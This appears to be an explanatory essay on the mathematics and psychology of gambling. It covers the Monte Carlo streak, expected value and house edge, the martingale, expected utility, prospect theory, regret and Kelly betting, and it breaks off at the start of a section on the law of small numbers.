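# Emotion, streaks and expected value in gambling

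## Expected value, independent events and the bets people make after a streak

Gamblers often change what they bet on, how much they bet and when they stop because of recent results or their mood, even in games whose odds stay the same from play to play. The best-known example is betting on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a losing streak makes a win more likely. Some of this betting may be emotional, as people often call it, but a calm gambler can also bet oddly because of a wrong belief about chance, and a few bets that look foolish rest on a reasonable belief.

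### The 26 blacks at Monte Carlo

The usual illustration is a story about the casino at Monte Carlo, where a roulette ball supposedly landed on black 26 times in a row on 18 August 1913. Fallacy Files' *The Gambler's Fallacy*, a web page on errors of reasoning, quotes the account in *How to Take a Chance*, a popular 1959 book by Darrell Huff and Irving Geis. In their telling, a "near-panicky rush" to bet on red began at about the fifteenth black. Players doubled and tripled their stakes, and after the twentieth black they thought there was "not a chance in a million of another repeat". The casino won some millions of francs.

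The evidence for all this is thin. Huff and Geis wrote 46 years after the event, and earlier accounts are hard to find. The local news in the 26 August issue of the Journal de Monaco (1913), the principality's weekly gazette, covers a festival committee's outing and harbour traffic but does not mention roulette. This omission is weak evidence, since an official gazette had no particular reason to report on a gaming table. Accounts also differ in their details. Owen (2011), in *The Monte Carlo fallacy*, says the heavy betting started after the tenth black. An answer on History Stack Exchange (2018) mentions a rival record of 32 reds at an American casino in 1943, but cites only a casino website for it.

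*The life and work of Major Percy Alexander MacMahon* (2016) says the statistician Karl Pearson found a weekly, *Le Monaco*, that printed the results of all the roulette games at Monte Carlo. Red and black came out nearly even, 50.15% to 49.85% over 16,141 spins. But one fortnight's results were so far from what chance would produce that Pearson declared Monte Carlo roulette "not a scientific game of chance". He blamed the wheels, though careless or invented records would have looked the same in print. For that reason, even a printed list of 26 blacks in a row might not prove that the streak happened.

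A Monte Carlo roulette wheel has 37 pockets: 18 black, 18 red and one green zero. The chance that the next 26 spins all land on black is (18/37)^26, or about 1 in 137 million. The chance that they all land on the same colour, red or black, is about 1 in 68 million. These odds are for a streak starting on one given spin, and a casino has many spins on which a streak could start. *Monaco Mathematics*, a 1927 newspaper article, reports 4,510 spins at one table in one week. At that pace, a single table would take about 1,140 years on average to produce 26 blacks in a row, and a room with ten tables would take about 57 years to produce 26 of the same colour. The story is therefore mathematically plausible, though this does not show that it happened.

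Huff and Geis describe both a belief that another black is nearly impossible and a mood of near panic. Either could explain the bets, and the anecdote gives no way to separate their effects.

### What a bet on red costs

The expected value of a bet is its average result, calculated by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the products. The University of Pittsburgh course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox* begin with a fair game in which the player wins $1 on red and loses $1 on black, each with probability 1/2. The expected value is (1/2 × $1) − (1/2 × $1), which is zero.

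Roulette is slightly worse than that because of the green pockets. An American double-zero wheel has 38 pockets: 18 red, 18 black and two green. A $1 bet on red wins $1 if the ball lands on red and loses $1 otherwise, so its expected value is

(18/38 × $1) − (20/38 × $1) = −$2/38, or a loss of about 5.26 cents.

The house edge is the share of the amount bet that the player loses on average, here 5.26%. O'Reilly's *Beating the Odds* treats it as part of a social contract between gamblers and casinos, in which players know the casino has to make a profit and accept the terms.

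On a single-zero wheel the house edge is 1/37, about 2.7%, and Ethier and Stefanello (2025), in *Long-term behavior of casino games*, show that it is the same for every standard bet. A bet that covers *m* numbers wins with probability *m*/37 and pays 36/*m* − 1 for each unit staked. Its expected value is

(*m*/37)(36/*m* − 1) − (1 − *m*/37) = −1/37.

The *m* cancels, so a player faces the same edge on single numbers as on colours. Some tables, however, return half the stake on an even-money bet such as red or black when zero comes up, which cuts the edge on those bets to 1/74.

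These calculations leave out earlier spins because spins of a fair wheel are independent events, meaning that the result of one does not change the probability of the next. *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background* (2018) repeats an old French remark that the roulette wheel has neither conscience nor memory. Events A and B are independent if P(A given B) = P(A). The probability of red on a double-zero wheel is 18/38 after either five reds or five blacks.

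Unlike spins of a roulette wheel, cards dealt from the same pack are not independent. If a dealer removes an ace from a full pack and doesn't put it back, the chance that the next card is an ace drops from 4/52 (7.7%) to 3/51 (5.9%). A card player who has just seen an ace is therefore right to think another is less likely, but it would be a mistake to think the same about a number that has just come up in roulette.

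The Monte Carlo players' "chance in a million" was fairly close to the chance, before the first spin, of 21 blacks in a row, which was about 1 in 3.7 million. But after 20 blacks had landed, the chance of another was 18/37, or 48.6%. The players compared the long streak with a single red, when they should have compared it with 20 blacks followed by a red, which was just as unlikely before the first spin.

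### The law of large numbers

There is a true theorem close to the false belief, which may be part of why the belief sounds sensible. The law of large numbers holds that, over many independent trials, the share of each outcome tends towards its probability. The week of spins in *Monaco Mathematics* contained 2,201 blacks, 2,197 reds and 112 zeros. That puts black at 48.8% and red at 48.7%, against a theoretical 48.6% for each. (The figures may be a little too neat. The most frequent number came up 135 times and the least frequent 110 times, a gap of 25, where chance would usually give a gap of about 45.)

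An early surplus becomes a smaller proportion of the results as the total grows. It is a mistake to think that the wheel reaches this balance by correcting itself. If another 1,000 spins follow the 26 blacks, they will contain on average about 486 reds and 486 blacks, so black will still be 26 ahead. But its share of the coloured results will have dropped from 100% to about 51.3%. After 10,000 further spins, the share will be about 50.1%, with black still 26 ahead on average.

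### Beliefs about streaks

The gambler's fallacy is expecting an outcome of an independent process to be less likely because it has just occurred, or more likely because it has not. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) describes a gambler who arrives at an American roulette table knowing that red comes up about 47% of the time, watches five reds, and then puts the chance of another red below 47%. A gambler who still puts the chance at 47% is correct, even though this means that red will probably not come up.

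The habit is much older than the Monte Carlo story. The treatise that repeats the French remark also quotes an old complaint that the mob is eager to bet on a number that has not come up for a long time.

In *Biases in casino betting*, Sundali and Croson (2006) studied four beliefs that gamblers can hold about the wheel or about themselves: the gambler's fallacy, the hot hand, and the opposite of each.

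| Belief | What the gambler expects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | An outcome that has just occurred is less likely to occur again | After five reds, a player bets on black because black is "due" |
| Hot-outcome belief | An outcome that has just occurred is more likely to occur again | After five reds, a player bets on red because red is "running" |
| Hot-hand belief | A person who has been winning will go on winning | After three winning bets, a player bets more because she is "on a roll" |
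| Belief in a limited stock of luck | A person who has been winning has used up some luck and will start to lose | After three winning bets, a player goes home before his luck runs out |

Writers often confuse the hot-hand belief with the gambler's fallacy, partly because "streak" can mean a run of one colour or a run of wins. Stafford (2015), in *What gambling monkeys teach us about human rationality*, uses roulette to illustrate both. Players who win and bet that their luck will hold have the hot-hand belief, and players who bet that a streak must end have the gambler's fallacy. A player can hold both beliefs at once. Someone who has just won three bets on red can think that black is due and also that she is on a roll, and so put a larger stake on black. Kong, Granic and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier research found both beliefs in casino players.

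The hot-outcome belief is sometimes reasonable, because a real wheel might be faulty. Suppose a player at Monte Carlo had thought before the streak that the wheel had a 1% chance of being faulty and landing on black 60% of the time, and was otherwise fair. The faulty wheel would produce 26 blacks in a row about 233 times as often as a fair one. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the player should then have been about 70% sure of the fault and put the chance of another black at roughly 57%, which would have made black a profitable bet. The 1% is probably far too high, since red and black mostly alternate around a roulette wheel and a tilt would favour neighbouring pockets of both colours. If the starting probability is one in a million, the player should be only about 0.02% sure of the fault after the same streak, and the estimated chance of black should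 hardly change. The Monte Carlo crowd bet on red, which the evidence does not favour in either case.

### Loss chasing and the two kinds of emotion

Loss chasing is betting larger amounts, at longer odds or for longer in order to recover losses. For example, a player who is $100 down and raises their bets from $5 to $25 to win the money back is chasing. The definition doesn't require the player to be upset or to have a false belief about the odds.

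A 2008 United States Tax Court case, quoted in Fallacy Files, shows why this question should stay open. A man who had won about $26.7 million in the California lottery, payable over 20 years, later took up slot machines and played in sessions of 8 to 48 hours, about 20 days a month. According to the court, he did not get excited when he won. An expert witness, a psychologist, testified that pathological gamblers believe they will win back all their losses if they play for long enough. On that account, a belief kept the man playing and excitement had little to do with it. But this is one man in a tax dispute, and the lack of excitement concerned his wins, so he may still have felt strongly about his losses. The witness also called this belief the "gambler's fallacy", a broader use of the term than the definition above.

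Researchers distinguish emotions by their cause. Integral emotion comes from the bet itself or its result, such as a player's frustration after six losing spins. Incidental emotion has an unrelated cause but is present when the player bets, as when a man buys extra lottery tickets because his football team won that afternoon.

*Decision-making after continuous wins or losses in a randomized guessing task*, a brain-imaging study of men, gives an example of the integral kind. The researchers arranged runs of wins and runs of losses in a guessing game. They concluded that wins raised the players' confidence. Activity at the front of the brain was stronger after losses, which they interpreted as a possible sign that the players were trying to control conflict or negative emotion. This interpretation of brain activity is weaker evidence of a feeling than asking the players would be.

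A mistaken belief about chance can also cause emotion. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote about men who badly wanted a son and grew anxious when they heard of other families' new boys, because they thought each boy made a girl more likely for them. This belief is an example of the gambler's fallacy. An observer who saw only the fathers' anxiety might easily have thought that it caused the belief.

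### When the belief costs money

At a double-zero roulette table, red has come up five times in a row. One player bets $10 on black, believing black is due, and another bets $10 on red out of habit. Each has an expected loss of 53 cents because red and black have the same probability and the same payoff. The gambler's fallacy therefore does not increase the expected loss as long as it only affects the choice of colour.

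Believing that a streak affects the next spin can save a gambler money. On a double-zero wheel, the previous five spins are all red or all black only about 4.8% of the time. A believer who bets $10 only after such streaks would make about five bets in 100 spins and lose $2.50 on average. A gambler with no theory who bets $10 on all 100 spins loses $52.63 on average.

The belief costs money when it raises stakes or keeps the player at the table. If the player who bets on all 100 spins triples the stake to $30 on ten of them, the expected loss rises from $52.63 to $63.16. Staying for another 50 spins at $10 to wait for black adds $26.32. In both cases the extra expected loss is 5.26% of the extra money staked, whichever colour the player picks.

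By doubling and tripling their stakes, the Monte Carlo players raised their expected loss by only one thirty-seventh of the additional money, or less if the table gave back half the stake on zero. Most of the casino's millions came from luck. If red had turned up on the sixteenth spin, the same bets would have cost the casino a lot of money, and the players' reasoning would have been just as bad.

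### The doubling system

The doubling system, or martingale, dates back at least to eighteenth-century France. The player bets on red, doubles the stake after every loss, and returns to the first stake after a win. Each win recovers all the losses since the previous win and leaves a profit equal to the first stake.

Say the player starts at $10 on a double-zero wheel and can afford six bets.

| Bet | Stake | Total lost if this bet also loses | Chance of having to make this bet |
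|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | 100% |
| 2 | $20 | $30 | 52.6% |
| 3 | $40 | $70 | 27.7% |
| 4 | $80 | $150 | 14.6% |
| 5 | $160 | $310 | 7.7% |
| 6 | $320 | $630 | 4.0% |

The chance of losing all six is (20/38)^6, about 2.1%. So the player wins $10 about 97.9% of the time and loses $630 about 2.1% of the time. The expected value is

(0.9787 × $10) − (0.0213 × $630) ≈ −$3.60.

The house edge gives the same average loss. Weighted by how often the player reaches each bet, the average amount staked in a round is $68.47, and 5.26% of that is $3.60. A single $10 bet on red loses 53 cents on average. The system loses about seven times as much because the player stakes about seven times as much.

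The player must still feel like they are winning much of the time. On average, they win 46 rounds, worth $460, before the round that loses $630. About half of all players would win all of their first 32 rounds.

Ethier and Stefanello prove that this holds generally, even when the gambler bases each stake on everything that has happened so far. As long as the stakes have an upper limit and do not shrink to zero, the gambler's total loss divided by the total amount staked approaches the house edge. Doubling with a table limit meets those conditions. Without a limit the result fails, and the doubling gambler is ahead after every win, but this requires unlimited money and a casino that accepts any bet.

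Ethier and Stefanello also tested a famous story about a system that raises the stake after wins, the reverse Labouchere. In *Thirteen against the Bank* (1976), Norman Leigh wrote that a team of English gamblers used it to win 800,000 francs in eight days at the casino in Nice in 1966. Each player keeps a list of numbers, starting with 1, 2, 3, 4, and bets the sum of the first and last. After a win, the player adds the amount of the bet to the end of the list, and after a loss, crosses out the first and last numbers. The result is many small losses and an occasional large win, the opposite of doubling. Ethier and Stefanello simulated the eight days a million times. Leigh reported 27 of the large wins, but no simulation produced more than nine, and they concluded that the book is fiction. The Monte Carlo streak is more plausible because it needs only one rare event at one of a great many tables.

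In the simulation, the team lost an average of about 1.35% of the money staked, as the theory predicts, but still finished ahead in about 27% of the eight-day sessions. A good number of people who try a losing system for a week will therefore make a profit, which may explain why people keep faith in systems.

### How a bet can depart from expected value

A person who knew the odds and cared only about expected value would not play roulette, so every bet in this section departs from that benchmark. One reason may be a false belief about the odds. A player who thinks black has a 60% chance after five reds expects to gain 20 cents on each dollar bet on black, so the bet makes sense given that belief.

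A bet after a streak can also come from a changed attitude to risk. A player who is $300 down may know the odds exactly and still put $300 on black, at an average cost of $15.79, because the chance of breaking even is now worth that much to him. Another player may bet for pleasure and know what it costs. Forty spins an hour at $10 each cost about $21 an hour on average, which some people would consider a fair price for entertainment. Whether these two players are irrational depends on the standard of rational choice, and expected value is only one possible standard.

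Emotion could influence any player who bets on black after five reds in a row. Panic might distort the player's estimate of the odds, frustration might make a large risk attractive, and excitement might be what the player is paying for. The bet could be the same in each case, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to ask players what they think the odds are, or change their mood and see whether the bet changes too.

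## What expected value can and cannot say about a gambler's rationality

Expected value gives the average cost of a bet. Calling a gambler irrational for paying that cost assumes that a rational person always maximises expected money, which mathematicians have doubted for almost three centuries.

Maximizing expected value can require reckless bets. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money, and a player with $25 can bet on it ten times. Each dollar bet on heads gains 20 cents on average, so a player who wants the highest expected balance must stake everything on every flip. The expected balance after ten flips is then about $155, against $37 for someone who stakes a fifth of the balance each time. But the player who stakes everything has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing and a 0.6% chance of ending with $25,600, so many sensible people would rather bet less.

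The usual argument for expected value is that results average out over many small bets. This is a good argument for a casino, but it is weak for a player who will probably run out of money by the third flip, before the results can average out.

### Bernoulli's expected utility

The classic case against maximising expected money is the St Petersburg game. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4, then 1/8 × $8), and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected value is infinite. Yet *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016) reports that people are generally unwilling to pay more than $10 to play.

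The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should weigh the usefulness of money, its utility, and that each extra dollar is worth less to a person who already has many. The expected utility of a bet is

EU = Σ *p*ᵢ × *u*(*w* + *x*ᵢ),

where *w* is the person's wealth, *x*ᵢ is the gain or loss in each outcome, *p*ᵢ is its probability and *u* is the utility of the resulting wealth. Bernoulli used the logarithm for *u*. With that curve, the St Petersburg game is worth exactly $4 to someone who has no other money.

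Logarithmic utility also makes people cautious. A person with $1,000 who bets $500 on a fair coin ends with $1,500 or $500, and to them this gamble is only as good as having $866 for certain. They would refuse the bet even though its expected value is zero, and would certainly refuse roulette.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea a firmer basis by proving that anyone whose choices meet a few conditions of consistency chooses as if maximising expected utility. The proof does not restrict the shape of the utility curve, so a person who values each extra dollar more than the last can bet on red and still meet every condition. Expected utility theory therefore rarely rules out a single bet as irrational, but it does rule out combinations of choices that no one curve could produce.

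### Why one person buys both insurance and lottery tickets

Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Insurance costs more than it pays back on average, so buying it fits a utility curve that flattens as wealth rises, while buying a lottery ticket fits one that steepens. *Something for Nothing* (2012), a paper on models of gambling, treats explaining why insured people gamble as a basic test for any theory, since buying insurance is almost as common as gambling.

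In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to use a single curve of utility against wealth to explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. As wealth rises, their curve flattens at first, steepens over a middle range, and flattens again at the top. A modest earner insures a house because losing it would mean a fall down the lower part of the curve. The same earner buys a lottery ticket because the prize would carry them across the middle range, perhaps into another social class.

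This works for some people but gives odd results for others. Someone whose wealth lies in the steep stretch should be glad to risk most of it on a fair coin toss, which few people do. Harry Markowitz replied in 1952 by positioning the bends relative to the wealth a person is used to, so that they move as the person gets richer.

Neither version explains small bets well. A $10 bet on red on a double-zero wheel raises expected utility only if the $10 the player could win is worth at least 20/18 as much to them as the $10 they could lose, or about 11% more. If a player would take the bet at every level of wealth over a range of $200, these increases multiply, and the $10 at the top of the range would have to be worth over eight times the $10 at the bottom, which is implausible.

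The economist Matthew Rabin applied the same kind of reasoning to caution. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, an online essay, summarises his result: if people turn down slightly favourable small bets because their utility curve bends, they must be absurdly cautious about large ones. In one of Rabin's examples, a woman who would refuse a 50:50 chance to lose $100 or gain $105 at any wealth below $350,000 would also, with $340,000, have to refuse a 50:50 chance to lose $10,000 or gain $5.5 million. The usefulness of $10 relative to people's total wealth is therefore unlikely to explain why they accept or refuse a $10 bet.

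### Prospect theory and two roulette bets

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built prospect theory to describe how people choose, without claiming that they ought to choose that way. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) gives the version that most researchers now use. It differs from expected utility in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, such as the money they arrived with, and they give each outcome a decision weight that differs from its probability.

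The value of a gain or loss *x* is

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes each further dollar count for a little less. The 2.25 is loss aversion: a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. For a probability *p*, the weight is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This curve raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones.

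The four numbers are medians from an experiment in which 25 graduate students chose between gambles and sure amounts on a computer over three sessions. The typical student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, almost three times its expected value, but a 95% chance of $100 at only $78. The pattern reversed for losses. The typical student would pay at most $84 to avoid a 95% chance of losing $100, and so would rather gamble than accept a sure loss of $90. Tversky and Kahneman found all four parts of the pattern (risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, caution for likely gains and unlikely losses) in 22 of the 25 students. The payoffs were hypothetical, though Tversky and Kahneman cite other experiments in which real money made little difference.

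On a double-zero roulette wheel, a $1 bet on a single number pays 35 to 1 and a $1 bet on red pays even money, but both have an expected value of −5.26 cents.

| | $1 on a single number | $1 on red |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 2.6% | 47.4% |
| Weight given to winning | 0.0940 | 0.4072 |
| Value of the prize | 22.84 | 1 |
| Weight given to losing | 0.8985 | 0.4705 |
| Value of losing $1 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
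| Score | +0.13 | −0.65 |

The score for the number is (0.0940 × 22.84) − (0.8985 × 2.25), or about +0.13, so the typical student from the experiment would accept the bet. The score for red is 0.4072 − (0.4705 × 2.25), or about −0.65, so the student would refuse it. The two bets have the same negative expected value, but the number's chance of winning is weighted at more than three times its probability, while red has no such overweighting to offset loss aversion.

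The positive score would turn negative if the player's weight for winning fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.8%. That weight is uncertain because Tversky and Kahneman say their weighting formula fits well for probabilities from 5% to 95%, and 1/38 is only 2.6%. They also warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. A $1 bet on two neighbouring numbers, which pays 17 to 1, has a 5.3% chance of winning. That is just inside the formula's range, and the bet scores −0.27.

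A decision weight is different from a belief about probability. The students saw the exact probabilities on the screen, so a player who gives a 2.6% chance a weight of 9.4% may still know that it is 2.6%. The formulas don't show whether that weight comes from hope, fear of missing out or a less emotional habit of comparing numbers.

### Regret and disappointment

Two groups of theories do name the feelings involved. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory in 1982, and David Bell put forward a similar idea in the same year. They assume that people foresee how they will feel when they compare what they got with what another choice would have paid, and count that feeling as part of the payoff. If a choice pays *x* where the alternative would have paid *y*, its value is

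*u*(*x*) + *R*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)),

where *R* is negative for regret and positive for the pleasure of having chosen well.

Suppose a person at a roulette table will see the result whether or not they bet. On red, they could regret either missing a $1 win or losing $1. The loss is more likely, so they keep the dollar. On a single number, they could miss a $35 win, which has a 1 in 38 chance, or lose $1, which has a 37 in 38 chance. They should bet if a $35 difference matters more than 37 times as much to them as a $1 difference. Regret therefore only has to grow slightly faster than the money for them to bet on the number but not on red, which is also what prospect theory predicts.

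According to disappointment theory, which Bell published in 1985 and Loomes and Sugden in 1986, people compare a result with what they had expected from the same choice. Losing a bet that had a 95% chance of winning hurts more than losing a long shot. This might be why people prefer a sure $80 to a 95% chance of $100.

In both theories, the gambler predicts a feeling, gives it a weight and chooses accordingly. The gambler may be quite calm while making this calculation. Loomes and Sugden called theirs a theory of rational choice, and avoiding regret seems no less rational than avoiding physical pain.

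Tversky and Kahneman report evidence against the regret version. They asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. In the first problem, the safe option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The risky option paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second problem was the same, except that both options paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. In the first problem, 68% of the managers chose the safe option, but in the second, 77% chose the risky one, and 53% made both of these choices.

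Under regret theory, nobody should switch. When the index rises by less than 30 points, the two options pay the same in both problems, so there is nothing to regret. Expected utility theory rules out the switch for a similar reason. Disappointment can explain it, because getting nothing is more disappointing when the other option guaranteed $25,000 and the chosen one was likely to pay it too, and much less so when nothing was the likely result anyway. Regret may still affect bets, but the experiment shows that it can't be the whole reason for choices like these.

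### Feelings at the moment of choice

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that theories of this kind leave out the emotions people feel while choosing. They distinguish anticipated emotions, which a person expects to feel later, from anticipatory emotions, such as fear or dread, which the person feels now in response to the risk. On this view, regret theory accounts for a gambler thinking "I will be sorry if I miss this," but leaves out the gambler's pounding heart while reaching for the chips.

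Feelings about a risk can conflict with a considered judgment of it because the two depend on different things. Judgment depends mostly on how likely and how serious the outcomes are. Feelings depend more on how vividly a person can picture an outcome and how soon it will come, and they change little when the probability changes. A jackpot may be about as exciting at one chance in 10 million as at one in a million. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when feeling and judgment conflict, people often follow the feeling and act against what they themselves think best. People with phobias do this when they avoid things they know to be harmless.

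Loewenstein and colleagues draw some of their evidence from comparing the choices people make for themselves with those they make for others or expect others to make. In a 1995 study they describe, anxious people made more cautious choices for themselves but not for a hypothetical other person. They also asked 115 students to imagine discovering, five miles from their destination, that their taxi driver was drunk. The students rated their own worry at 3.71 out of 5 and the average student's at 3.16, and thought they were more likely than the average student to get out and walk.

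The taxi result fits the theory, but it would also fit if students commonly think they are more sensible than their classmates. Most of this evidence also concerns fear, which makes people avoid risks. Some other feeling, such as excitement or anger at a loss, must lead a gambler to bet against their own judgment, and evidence for that has to come from studies of gambling itself.

Calling a bet a bad idea and placing it anyway can be a sign that a gambler has been carried away by emotion, because a gambler who had counted future regret as part of the payoff should stand by the bet.

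### Gambling as paid entertainment

In 1993 the economist John Conlisk gave a mathematical form to the defence that gamblers are paying for fun. He took a cautious person with ordinary expected utility and added a tiny utility from gambling itself. In the model, this person still buys insurance, because the stakes are large compared with the thrill, but also makes small bets and buys lottery tickets.

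A small bet needs only a little enjoyment to be reasonable. For someone with $20,000 and logarithmic utility, a $10 bet on red on a double-zero roulette wheel costs about 53 cents, nearly all of it from the house edge, so the bet is reasonable if the spin is worth 60 cents of enjoyment. A $1,000 bet costs the same person about $78, including about $25 for the added risk. By this reasoning, a person should bet small amounts and avoid large ones, unless the thrill grows with the stake.

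Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, prove that the defence has a drawback, because almost any utility of gambling leads a person to break a basic rule of rational choice. One such rule is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another is stochastic dominance, which rules out choosing an option that can only match the alternative or do worse. Someone who enjoys risk for its own sake might, for instance, turn down a sure $10 for a gamble paying $10 or $9.99.

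That looks foolish only if money is all that counts. If the fun is worth two cents, the gamble is the better purchase. But an observer who can assume as much fun as needed can excuse any bet, so the defence needs an independent check. One obvious check is whether gamblers spend what they meant to spend. A person who buys an evening's entertainment for $50 should usually be willing to leave when the $50 is gone.

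### Gamblers who break their own plans

The economist Nicholas Barberis offered one reason why gamblers might not follow their own plans. In his 2012 model of casino gambling, a person with prospect-theory preferences can make a series of even-money bets and leave at any time. The person plans to stop after losing and keep going after winning. This plan offers a likely small loss and an unlikely large gain, which someone with these preferences finds attractive. Once play begins, however, the person keeps going after losing and stops after winning.

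Barberis used fair bets, but the 1992 parameters give the same result on a double-zero wheel. Suppose a player plans to bet $1 on red, let the winnings ride, and leave after the first loss or six straight wins. The plan has a 1.1% chance of making $63 and otherwise loses $1. At each point, the player compares stopping with continuing, measuring gains and losses from the start of the evening.

| Point in the evening | Score for stopping | Score for carrying on |
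|---|---|---|
| Before the first bet | 0 | +0.15 (following the plan) |
| After losing the first $1 | −2.25 | −1.95 (betting another $1 on red) |
| After four wins, $15 ahead | 10.84 | 9.11 (trying for two more wins) |

This player would turn down a single $1 bet on red but accepts the plan, even though the plan loses 28 cents on average and the single bet loses five. After losing, the player bets again because a reasonable chance of getting back to zero seems better than a certain loss. After four wins, the player leaves early because the $63 now takes only two more wins and is no longer a long shot. The player has learned nothing new about the wheel, and the model does not include anger or excitement.

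*A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory*, which gives a method for solving the model, attributes the inconsistency to probability weighting. An outcome that seems unlikely when the gambler enters the casino can seem fairly likely during play, so the gambler weights it differently. The theory can also predict too much gambling. In a 2015 version with no closing time, Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack found that a gambler with these preferences keeps gambling until bankrupt.

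Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, tested the prediction on 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, most of whom were betting on currencies with borrowed money. Whenever traders opened a position, the broker made them set a loss limit and a gain limit at which it would close. The most common habit, found in 46% of traders, was to set the loss limit closer than the gain limit. But when a position was losing, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, and when it was winning, they most often sold before it reached the gain limit. By the time positions closed, the typical loss limit was further away than the gain limit.

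Traders may change their minds because of news, so Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments with up to 26 rounds of fair 50:50 bets of 50 cents. One group had to set binding limits in advance. Of those who chose to play, 84% planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains, with an average loss limit of $4.20 and an average gain limit of $7.99. Another group decided round by round and was over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it. The two groups were different people, but in a further experiment each player set limits and could later override them. Of those who reached a limit, 80.7% kept betting.

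The entertainment defence does not easily explain this. If players stayed late because the game was more fun than they expected, winners should have stayed late too, but they left early. People were also 13 percentage points more likely to start playing when binding limits were available, which suggests that some knew they needed restraint. The defence still applies to people who set a budget and keep to it.

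The gambler's fallacy could make a player continue after a loss because a win seems due. But someone who firmly believed this would have planned to continue after losing, and few people did. Frustration is a better explanation, because people might not foresee it when they plan. But Heimer and colleagues did not measure feelings, and Barberis's model produces the same change from plan to behavior without including emotion. So a broken plan is evidence that a gambler is inconsistent, but it doesn't prove that emotion was the cause.

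It is also unclear which choice is the mistake, since probability weighting shapes the plan too. To examine this, Heimer and colleagues asked 160 more people, after the first round, for the most they would be willing to win or lose in total. With their attention on the final result, people again set lower limits for losses than for gains. The researchers took this as support for judging people by their plans.

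### How much to stake on a favourable bet

When the odds favour the gambler, the harder problem is how much to bet, and the player who staked everything on the 60% coin bet too much. In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out a rule for calculating what fraction of the balance to bet so that money grows fastest over a long series of bets.

For an even-money bet with a chance *p* of winning, a player who stakes a fraction *f* multiplies the balance by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. The long-run growth rate per bet is

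*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. For the 60% coin this gives 20%. A player with $25 stakes $5, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss, and the balance typically grows by about 2% per flip. Staking 40% is so much too large that the typical balance slowly shrinks, even though every bet is favourable. For red at roulette, the formula gives a negative fraction, which means not betting at all.

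Maximising this growth rate is the same as maximising Bernoulli's logarithmic utility when the balance is all the money a person has. The rule is therefore optional, and someone with $50,000 in the bank and $25 in the game can reasonably take bigger risks with the $25.

Haghani and Dewey tested the 60% coin on 61 people, mainly students of economics and finance and young finance professionals. Each got $25 and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, and the instructions stated the 60% chance of heads in bold. Players could bet any part of their balance on heads or tails and would keep what they had at the end, up to $250. They learned of this limit only when they made a bet that could reach it. In simulations, betting a constant 10% to 20% of the balance on heads reached the limit about 95% of the time.

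Only 21% of the players reached the payout limit (Haghani and Dewey counted anyone who finished with at least $200). Another 28% went broke, finishing with less than $2, and the average payout was $91. The average stake was a seemingly prudent 15% of the balance, but people swung between tiny bets and huge ones. Some thought it best to double their bets after losses. Eighteen players staked their whole balance on a single flip. Betting it all on heads was right for a player who cared only about expected money, at least until the player knew about the limit, but by Kelly's rule it was one of the worst bets available.

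The bets on tails are harder to defend. Each dollar bet on tails lost 20 cents on average, while a dollar on heads gained 20 cents. Yet 67% of the players bet on tails at least once, and 48% did so more than five times. Switching from heads to tails lowered the average return by 40 cents per dollar bet, whereas switching colours at a roulette table doesn't change it.

A few bets on tails could be curiosity. Some players may also have doubted the stated odds, although 75% of those who answered a question about them afterwards said they believed the coin was biased as described. But 13 players bet on tails more than a quarter of the time, and they were more likely to do it just after a run of heads. Doubt about the coin would not explain that timing, because a run of heads is evidence that the coin favours heads. The gambler's fallacy would explain it, but only in a strong form, because to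 expect a profit from tails, a player had to think the run had raised the chance of tails from 40% to more than 50%.

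## Why a reversal seems due: theories of the gambler's fallacy

Some players in the 60% coin experiment bet on tails after a run of heads, though every toss favoured heads. Researchers disagree about why people expect a reversal, and especially about whether this expectation is a mistake in reasoning or a fair conclusion from limited experience.

### The law of small numbers

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known explanation in 1971, and jokingly called it belief in the law of small numbers. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2018), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, define it as an exaggerated belief that small samples will reflect the population they come from. Someone with this belief applies the law of large numbers to as few as ten tosses, so after five heads in a row, they expect extra tails in the next few tosses to restore the balance.

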